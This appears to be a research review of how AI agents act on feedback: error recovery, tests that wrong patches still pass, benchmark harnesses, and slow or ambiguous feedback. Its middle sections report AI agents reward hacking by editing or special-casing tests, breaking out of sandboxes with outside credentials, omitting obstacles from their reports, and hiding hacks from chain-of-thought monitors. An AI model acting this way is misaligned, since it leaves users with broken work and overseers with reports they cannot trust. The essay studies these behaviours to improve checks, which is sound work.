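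The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs the test, accepted such settings as fair if they are general-purpose and open to all users. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. With one hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

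ARC Prize now reports results for some models with two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model selects which notes to carry forward. The adapted harness also carries over the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives that model's best scores as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one. The gap was widest, at 17.5% versus 98.0%, when the model reasoned only briefly before each move.

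GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one. The adapted run cost $4,100 and the standard run $24,200, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Changing the harness added about 30 points, while moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness added fewer than 8. An agent that finished every level with 19% more moves than the human baseline would also score about 70%, so the gap does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra failed 30% of the games.

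Both harnesses gave the model the same games and showed it the results of its moves, but they differed in how much of its earlier thinking the model kept. These results suggest that an agent uses new feedback better when it remembers what it concluded from old feedback. This is evidence against clearing everything after a failure, but not against removing the text of a failed call.

With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The scores don't measure how often it recovered from a mistake, but using so few moves left little room for repeating mistakes, apart from moves that changed nothing in the game, which don't count towards the score. The games are a favourable setting for acting on feedback, however, because the same move in the same position always has the same result.

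### What recovery requires

The recovery rate in the two-state model combines three abilities. An agent has to notice that something is wrong, locate the error, and respond with a different action that works. If each depends on the one before, the recovery rate is roughly

r = P(notice) × P(locate, having noticed) × P(fix, having located).

An agent can notice an error only if it expects something that the feedback can contradict. In a maze game where ARC Prize let it write and run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote one program to model the moving patrols and another to check its predictions against what it observed. The commercial agents in Lin and colleagues' study often saw no sign that their patches were faulty, because the patches passed the tests the agents had chosen to run.

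Errors are harder to locate outside programming. A simulated household robot may learn only that it did not complete its task, and a system that extracts financial data can find the right figure but fail because it is in the wrong format. Wang, Hu and colleagues built a harness that uses earlier failures to identify what usually goes wrong in each kind of task, and offers the agent only remedies for those problems. Agents did better on average with this harness than with a general guide to recovery. On the household tasks, though, a version that chose from all the remedies without a diagnosis was equally accurate, so most of the benefit there may have come from trying remedies and checking which ones worked. An agent that starts again instead of repairing the error needs to know only how far back to go.

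Gumaan's small models failed most visibly at the last step, fixing the error. If an agent notices 90% of its errors, locates 80% of those and fixes half of the ones it locates, r is 36%. With a 1% error rate per step, it is on course about 97% of the time. If it repeats failed actions so often that it fixes only 5% of the errors it locates, r falls to 3.6% and the agent is on course 78% of the time, even though its feedback is just as good.

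Forcing the agent to try something else can make matters worse when actions have lasting effects. Gumaan points out that an agent that keeps inventing new calls after several failures may do more damage than one that is stuck, so it still needs a limit on its steps and a person to confirm risky actions.

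## Whether passing the check means reaching the goal

An agent that acts on every failed test ends up with a program that passes the tests, but it may not be the program somebody wanted. Retrying until a check passes removes only the results that fail, so wrong results that pass remain.

### A fix that breaks the gift cards

Suppose an online shop rejects discount codes typed in lower case, and someone asks an agent to fix this. The shop stores its codes in upper case, and its tests cover codes typed in upper, lower and mixed case. The agent's first patch converts whatever the customer types to lower case. The tests fail, so the agent converts everything to upper case instead, and now every test passes. But gift cards go through the same function, and their codes are case-sensitive. Any gift card with a lower-case letter in its code has stopped working, and no test covers gift cards.

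Feedback corrected the first mistake. It can't correct the second, however often the agent runs the tests.

Retrying until the tests pass adds to the problem, because it selects for any patch that passes, including wrong ones. Suppose that of every 100 patches the agent might write, 80 fail the tests, 10 are right, and 10 pass but break gift cards. An agent that submits its first patch succeeds 10% of the time and breaks gift cards undetected 10% of the time. An agent that retries until the tests pass does each 50% of the time, which matches the earlier formula for imperfect checks. Retrying therefore makes both success and undetected failure five times as likely.

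On a harder task, only 1% of patches might be right, while 10% still pass the test but break gift cards. Ten out of eleven passing patches would then be wrong. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence of success on hard tasks, unless wrong results that pass also become rarer.

Training selects in the same way. If a developer rewards every patch that passes the check, one that breaks gift cards gets the same reward as a correct fix, and the model will tend to produce whichever kind is easier.

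The agent in this example made an ordinary mistake, but agents can also reward hack, which means satisfying a check or score without doing what it was meant to measure, for example by deleting a failing test. Reward hacking makes it more common for wrong results to pass, and a capable agent may find ways to do it even when it has almost no chance of doing the task properly.

### Wrong patches that pass

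SWE-bench has the same weakness as the shop's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark skips test files that the developers didn't change when they fixed the bug. The paper also introduced PatchDiff, a method for generating tests that reveal differences in behavior between an agent's patch and the developers' fix.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews results for 877 patches that three systems wrote and the benchmark accepted. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 were wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught.

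A patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong. Researchers examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 right and 51 uncertain. Sometimes nobody had specified what the program should do with the input, and sometimes the developers' fix had accidentally changed the program's behaviour. If the shop had never recorded whether gift card codes distinguish upper and lower case, a reviewer couldn't tell which patch was right.

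The software that reads the test results can also be wrong. A separate audit, UTBoost, changed the outcomes of 64 patches on one version of SWE-bench and 79 on another by fixing that software, without changing any tests.

METR (2026) compared passing the tests with a stricter standard, whether a project would accept the patch. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into three of the SWE-bench projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Success rates were 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

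Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, like the gift card patch. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. As models improved, the problems became less serious. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely changed, but many of the failures were now only poorly written instead of failing the tests.

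METR doesn't conclude that agents can't meet the maintainers' standard. Each agent submitted once and never saw a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The agents might have met the standard more often if the loop had included maintainers' reviews. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may also do better.

If developers were training models to pass tests at the expense of everything else, the gap between the test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate should widen over time. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the difference was statistically weak. It largely disappeared when METR counted only the models that were the best at their release. METR had made a similar comparison in 2025, but with its own staff as reviewers, a single model and 18 much harder tasks, so the two comparisons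 can't establish a trend.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

It is usually hard to tell whether an agent misunderstood a task or exploited the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by altering tests to contradict the task's description. For example, a test might require a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. An agent can pass such a test only by violating the description, so its pass rate measures how often it cheats.

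One kind of alteration changes a single expected answer in the tests, and the other adds a second test that requires a different answer for the same input. Agents were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a test that was wrong.

On real repository bugs, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks where one expected answer in the tests had been changed, and in 54% of tasks where the tests contradicted each other. On short programming problems with one changed answer, it cheated in only 2.9%. Agents edited the tests or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. Some returned an object that counts as equal to anything. Others counted the calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second call, which satisfies two contradictory tests.

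The cheating rate includes some behavior that many programmers would forgive. An agent that corrects the altered test to match the description has disobeyed an instruction, but its program may still be good. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder passed contradictory tests mainly by editing them, so their rates may overstate the problem more than those of GPT-5 and o3, which cheated in a wider range of ways.

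Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate on the original bugs from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Both changes are small, but the same feedback increased both success and cheating, as in the gift card example.

### Rates in 2026 models

Later models cheat less in tests of this kind, though the tests differ too much to combine into one trend. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's capabilities and safety), Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% of impossible coding problems and Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5%. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 37.5% for Opus 4.6 and 20% for Mythos Preview. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction lowered Mythos Preview's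 rate but raised Opus 4.6's from 24.0% to 31.6%.

Anthropic's November figures come from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The agent could solve most of them only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of the fall could come from recognising the test. Anthropic says this suspicion makes the model's behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

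The security company Gray Swan compared recent models from several developers. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan warns that even low rates add up, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 4.1% would more likely than not cheat at least once in 17 opportunities, and one with a rate of 0.8% at least once in 87. However, agents may cheat less often in ordinary work than in scenarios written to tempt them.

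Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own coding model, found the opposite trend in a 2026 experiment. It compared models' scores on a multilingual version of SWE-bench when they could find known fixes and when a stricter harness limited their access. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter harness. Newer models generally lost more than older ones, though OpenAI's models didn't show the same increase. Finding a published fix takes skill, so better models may be better at this kind of cheating until developers train them not to do it. The drop doesn't measure how often a model cheated, because it might have solved some of those bugs without looking up the answer.

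An agent can also do the work properly but report it badly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A person who reads only the report would then miss some of what the agent learned from its environment.

It is less clear how far the habit spreads. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated on other graded tasks but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, it would help with such requests.

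### A penalty that hid the evidence

Developers often look for reward hacking in a model's written reasoning, where the model may describe a shortcut before taking it. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking in a stronger model this way. When they also made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, light optimisation produced agents that were more capable and better aligned.

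Google later found that a penalty for taking shortcuts, meant for a model's actions, had accidentally also been applied to its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines the effect in a small training run that was not part of any released model, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

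These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. If the signs in the solutions track actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Most of the fall in suspicious vocabulary therefore came from the model describing hacks differently or not mentioning them, rather than from hacking less.

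In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in wording. The comparison doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the rise in hacking, which could have come from the rest of the training. Developers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but it only mentioned them less often, which removed some of the evidence that it was still taking them.

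Training a model to be candid before reinforcement learning may make reward hacking easier to detect. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to admit when a hint had influenced its answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded following misleading hints. Afterwards, 6% of the model's responses were undetected hacks, compared with 88% without the earlier training. The model still followed the hints, but it admitted their influence 94% of the time, so a monitor could detect the hacking.

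### What better checks achieve

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from editing them or writing special cases for them. In ImpossibleBench, this reduced cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original problems because they had less information. Making the tests visible but read-only restored their performance, though agents still cheated in ways that didn't require editing the tests. Hidden tests work best as a final check, because an agent that can submit without limit and see each result is again optimising against them.

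Hidden tests are less useful for detecting reward hacking afterwards. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents easy opportunities to cheat on programming problems. A model judge caught clear cases well, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In ImpossibleBench, however, model judges caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on repository bugs.

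Two easier measures from ImpossibleBench address the agent's motive for cheating. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on short problems with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. The second measure lets an agent stop and ask for a person, which gives it an alternative to failing or cheating when a task is impossible. On repository bugs with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a relatively small drop in performance on the original bugs. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

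Using several checks helps to the extent that they miss different errors. Among the 877 SWE-bench patches, PatchDiff flagged the 215 that the developers' wider tests hadn't caught, but only 45 of the 68 that failed those tests, so neither check could replace the other. PatchDiff needs a correct fix to compare with, which makes it better suited to auditing benchmarks than to work on a new bug. Developers can also look for loopholes in advance. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search benchmarks for ways to score without doing the task.

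People can notice problems that no test covers, as METR's maintainers did. But their judgments vary, since they rejected about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had merged. And if people review only a sample, they may not see a rare problem. If 1% of patches break gift cards, a random sample of 50 patches has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Reviewing samples is a good way to estimate how often a check is wrong, which can justify a better check, but it repairs only the patches in the sample.

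### What a formal proof settles

A formal specification states in mathematical language what a program must do, so that a proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof that the program does it. If the shop's specification required every valid gift card code to keep working, no patch that broke one could have a valid proof. But whoever writes the specification has to think of gift cards, as does whoever writes the tests.

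The median function shows how a specification can look right and still be wrong. A common definition of a median is a number such that at least half the list is less than or equal to it and at least half is greater than or equal to it. In the list 1, 2, 3, 4, three numbers are at most 3 and two are at least 3, so 3 qualifies, as do 2 and 2.5. The planner's faulty function, which sorts the list and returns the upper of the two middle values, meets this specification for every list that isn't empty. Lean would accept a correct proof of that, even though the function returns 3 when the user wants 2.5.

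Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it can correctly accept the proof even if that statement mistranslates the original request. An agent that writes both the statement and the proof can make its job easier by choosing a weaker statement, which is why Requena and colleagues' harness checks that the theorem hasn't changed.

Developers can test a specification by trying to prove properties that should follow from it. For example, the median should be a single number, but trying to prove this from the definition above fails on 1, 2, 3, 4, which shows that the definition is incomplete. Requiring the average of the two middle values would fix this, as would requiring the lower of the two, which gives 2. Only the person who asked for the function can say which they meant.

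## Whether the results carry over to slow, costly or ambiguous feedback

Most experiments so far gave agents feedback that came within seconds, cost almost nothing and was usually right about what it checked. Outside coding and mathematics, feedback is often worse. A shopkeeper who changes a price may wait weeks to see the effect on sales. A surgeon can't repeat an operation to find out whether another method would have worked better. Two experts can read the same research proposal and disagree about whether it is good.

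Feedback is slow if it arrives only after the agent has taken many steps. It is costly if the agent can make only a few attempts or can't undo them. It is ambiguous if it is often wrong, or if competent people would judge the same work differently. In many jobs the feedback has all three defects, but each does a different kind of damage.

### Slow feedback

Suppose an agent has a 500-step task with a 1% error rate per step, and must redo a stretch of steps whenever the verdict on it is bad. The work it has to do depends heavily on how often a verdict arrives:

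| Steps between verdicts | Chance that a stretch is free of errors | Average steps needed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 553 |
| 50 | 61% | 826 |
| 100 | 37% | 1,366 |
| 250 | 8% | 6,168 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 76,099 |

These figures assume that every verdict is right, that any error spoils the stretch of work it occurs in, and that the agent never repairs an error by itself. With a verdict only at the end, the agent needs about 150 attempts on average, which would take more than 12 years if each verdict took a month. Running 150 attempts at once would cut the wait to a month, with a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, but it would require 150 copies of whatever the agent is working on. An agent running a shop couldn't do this, because the shop has only one set of customers.

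A late pass/fail result also carries little information. Runs of 500 steps succeed so rarely that the result is largely predictable from the success rate, so it provides only 0.06 bits on average, compared with 0.45 bits for a result on ten steps. Locating a single error among 500 steps takes about 9 bits.

The world also changes while the agent waits for feedback. Errors can spread, as the data-rate theorem describes, and other events can hide the effect of the agent's action. A shop that raises its prices in November can't easily separate the effect of the higher prices on sales from the effect of Christmas.

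### Costly attempts

Suppose an attempt succeeds 20% of the time, fails harmlessly 75% of the time and does permanent damage 5% of the time. An agent that keeps trying will succeed before doing any damage in 80% of cases and do the damage first in the other 20%. If it can make only three attempts, its chance of success falls to 46%. A perfect verifier doesn't change any of these numbers, because it detects the damage only after it has happened. A safe place to practise would help, as would having a person approve the risky step.

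With few attempts, it is also hard to learn which methods work. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 trials of each method by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference). A coding agent could run both sets of trials in an afternoon, but a shop that tries one promotion a month would need more than 60 years.

### Ambiguous verdicts

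If half the cases deserve a yes and a yes-or-no judge errs equally often in both directions, each verdict carries about 0.22 bits of information when the judge is right 77% of the time, but only about 0.03 bits when it is right 60% of the time. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a majority vote that is right 95% of the time takes nine judges with 77% accuracy or about 65 with 60% accuracy.

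Balanced cases also make a weak judge look more reliable than it would be when most proposals are bad. If one proposal in ten is good, 27% of the proposals that the 77%-accurate judge approves are good, compared with 14% for the 60%-accurate judge. An agent that keeps submitting proposals until such a judge approves one will usually end up with a bad one.

Some ambiguity comes from experts wanting different things, and more votes will then only show which preference is more common. Another reading will help if the disagreement is noise, for example because one expert misread the proposal.

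### Research inside OpenAI

In OpenAI's November report on its own agents, success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code to serve models. A Russian account of the same report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

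Writing code comes at the bottom of that list even though code is easy to test, so ease of testing alone doesn't explain success. One possible reason is that code for serving models has to work on many machines under heavy load, and ordinary tests are poor at showing whether it will. Monitoring has a separate advantage, because a training run constantly produces measurements and the agent only has to watch them. Sahai and Mitter made a similar point about control systems, where watching a system over a poor connection is far easier than steering it.

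The kinds of work also differ in difficulty, and people choose which tasks to delegate to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The figures are evidence against a simple rule that coding is easy and everything else is hard, but they can't isolate the effect of feedback.

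The 29% figure casts doubt on the expectation that agents will build their own feedback in new fields, because a training or test environment is what provides that feedback.

People still make most of the judgments about research. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of the people who worked on pre-training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said their own idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers also complained of low-quality output that needed close review before anyone used more computing power on it.

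### Running experiments and judging proposals

Two benchmarks with nearly the same name give opposite impressions of how well models judge research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model designs experiments and learns from their results. The model chooses each experiment, a fixed coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the cycle repeats until the model has used 40 hours on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours have passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the eight tasks and compared each model with the best human attempt at each.

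To reach the same score, those experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and the model's run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Measured by this computing ratio, frontier models have doubled their efficiency every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have kept doubling only about every 14 months. Both can be true if progress on a task flattens out, because an expert then needs many more experiments to match a slightly better result.

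Feedback in TasteVal is fairly costly, because it uses up a limited budget, but it isn't ambiguous. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models without letting them run experiments. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and predicts which one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

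To build the test, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them, four to a proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs. Human experts are therefore good at this task only in the clearest cases.

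Fable 5's lead over the other models may be partly due to luck. If all 19 models in the test had guessed independently, the chance of at least one scoring 60% would have been roughly 40%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by as much when it had to score proposals one at a time, which would be unlikely if it were guessing.

Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on those 18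 pairs. Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others, and several models used them to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had much chance to do well, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule. More time might raise both scores, but it is less clear whether the gap between them would close.

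Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues count both among the best models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points, but the result still suggests that doing well on those tests doesn't guarantee good judgment of proposals.

Other safety research, such as making models harder to jailbreak or finding a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden in a model, produces a number that anyone can check. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, calls these "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people can delegate them even to AIs they don't trust. An agent that can measure every method can try several and drop the bad ones, whereas an agent that can only read proposals has to rely on its own opinion of which will work.

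People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising, as frmsaul points out. They also have to deal with questions that are hard to settle by measurement, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

A third benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), checks research proposals against later publications. Six models read the literature up to 2025 in four research areas and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The score measures how well a model anticipates a field, and only indirectly how good its ideas are, because a proposal nobody pursued could still have been a good one.

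### Patients, customers and clients

Medicine combines ambiguous evidence with slow and sometimes irreversible outcomes. Microsoft tested its AI system MAI-DxO against physicians on simulated versions of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and the physicians could both ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis, and the system was right more often.

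A single symptom or test rarely settles a diagnosis, so this is good evidence that AI can combine ambiguous observations and choose which to request next. It is weaker evidence about slow or costly feedback. A simulated test returns its result immediately, while a real biopsy can take days, during which the patient may get worse or start the wrong treatment. Every case also had a known correct diagnosis, which a practising doctor sometimes never learns.

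A shop gets plenty of feedback, but that feedback can be misleading. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop for its employees. The model sometimes told customers to send payments to an account it had made up, so the money never arrived. When employees asked for tungsten cubes, it started selling metal objects without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.

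An agent that watched only its orders would have mistaken brisk sales for success. If a cube costs the shop $60 and sells for $50, orders come in quickly but each one loses $10. But the agent could have searched for the wholesale price and noticed the missing payments in its account. Much of this failure came from the agent not checking, which better feedback alone wouldn't fix. The model is also old by now, and this is only one shop.

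Agents have improved quickly at paid freelance work since then. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index tests them on real projects from freelancing sites and measures how often the result is acceptable. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best agents now succeed on about a fifth of projects, up from 2.5% a year ago. Some agents have tried to pass off a generated image as a 3D rendering, a form of reward hacking that works only if the client doesn't check the result closely.

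Companies test models on office work by turning it into questions with known answers or lists of requirements. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* describes a test in which models must find figures in real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, each attempt would have a 91% chance of being right. A client who can't check the answers won't know which ones are wrong.

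In a legal test from the same launch, the work must meet every requirement in a detailed brief, and a material factual error such as an invented citation means a score of zero. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The detailed brief removes most of the ambiguity before the model starts, whereas a real client may not know all the requirements until the first draft arrives. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

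### Robots

A robot's feedback arrives quickly, but the robot has to interpret it, and some of its actions can't be undone. In November the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that each model got five practice runs per task and then faced unfamiliar rooms and lighting. All nine earned full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but the best model overall, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

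The models struggled most with picking things up. None got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in total. Whenever a model moved a box onto a shelf, the robot had pressed it between its palms without closing its fingers. In a separate experiment with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once despite a warning in their instructions, and a robot in a real kitchen could not try again with the same dish.

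*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models that can interpret images. The best model at planning household, navigation and scientific procedures completed 80.3% of 157 tasks. The best at controlling a robot's arm and gripper completed 47.8% of 182. Qwen-Max answered spatial questions about as accurately as GPT-6 Astra (68.9% against 69.4%) but completed fewer than half as many planning tasks, so accurate spatial perception did not guarantee success at planning.

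Many runs failed after a good start. A robot would grasp an object and then lose it, or put it in the wrong part of the right fixture. Some robots issued the command to sit down and then stopped without being seated. More computation helped unevenly. A model could repair its code until the program ran again and still not move the object, since running without errors is useful feedback on the code but doesn't show where the object is. Models that reviewed their own answers could also change right ones to wrong ones.

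Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, varied the feedback that three small models got after failing at simulated household tasks. Telling the models again that the task had failed helped little. When the researchers also supplied the cause, such as a step the robot had skipped, success rates rose from 22% to 28%, from 20% to 27% and from 20% to 24%. These gains were modest, and the models still failed most tasks. Similarly, in the FLARE results for code, naming the faulty line helped more than giving execution results alone.

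Some delays come from the harness, and developers can remove them without changing the model or the environment. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra's successor or a related Astra model had to stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms.

With the original controls, the model paused to reason after nearly every command. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With new controls that let it set the speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes and at less than a tenth of the cost. The gap is large, even though each set of controls was tried only ten times.

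### Simulators, rubrics and learned judges

If the real outcome comes too late or costs too much to obtain, developers can use a faster substitute. A simulator predicts the outcome, a rubric breaks a vague judgment into specific questions, and a learned judge is a model trained or instructed to give the verdict a person would.

Existing scientific software can serve as both a simulator and a verifier. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned each of 500 programs, from fields such as engineering, molecular biology and earth science, into six tasks. The agent sees some inputs with the program's outputs and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The harness then tests the new program on hidden inputs. For example, the agent might see a gear with 6 teeth and have to reproduce one with 18. In one case a model's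 program passed all six visible tests but crashed on a hidden value it couldn't handle.

Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of the 3,000 tasks on its first attempt. Training a smaller model on successful runs raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 47.9% to 53.6%. People still had to write rules for comparing outputs in each field, because two correct results can differ in the last decimal place or file format. The programs also return only what their developers built into them, so an agent can match a simulation of a chemical reaction perfectly and learn nothing about effects the simulation leaves out.

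An inaccurate simulator can still be worth using. Suppose its errors are independent of the designs' quality and vary as much as quality does. If an agent picks the design with the highest simulated score out of 10, its choice will on average be 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical design. The top scorer out of 1,000 will be 2.3 standard deviations better, compared with 3.2 if the simulator were perfect. But the simulator will score that design 4.6 standard deviations above a typical one, twice its real advantage, so searching more designs finds better ones but also increases the overestimate. The result can be much worse if the agent learns where the simulator is wrong and picks designs that exploit those errors.

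In TASTE, giving Fable 5 the researchers' scoring guide raised its accuracy from 46% to 60%. But a learned judge with 60% accuracy provides about 0.03 bits of information per verdict on balanced cases, which makes it a poor optimisation target. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

A learned judge can be more useful when it reports the cause of a failure. Pan and colleagues took successful simulated robot runs, introduced one known fault into each, such as a badly placed grip, and trained a model to identify the fault and propose a repair. With the same budget and the same model writing the robot's code, the trained model's diagnoses raised success by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with the untrained model's. The researchers chose the faults and could reproduce them, which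 is harder to do with a failing business.

Many of these methods also rely on being able to start again. In the recovery harness by Wang, Hu and colleagues, an agent tries one remedy, and if the verifier reports a failure, it tries the next. For household tasks, the simulator returns everything to its original position between attempts. Extracting figures from financial documents has no side effects, so nothing needs resetting. In a real household, an agent's actions do have side effects, and there is no simulator to reset them.

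### Whether the skill transfers

Optimists argue that coding and mathematics teach general habits, such as predicting what should happen, checking whether it did and going back to the last point that worked. ARC-AGI-3 offers some support, because the model hasn't seen the rules of its games before. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of it. TasteVal, the medical cases and the eightfold rise in acceptable freelance work also offer some support.

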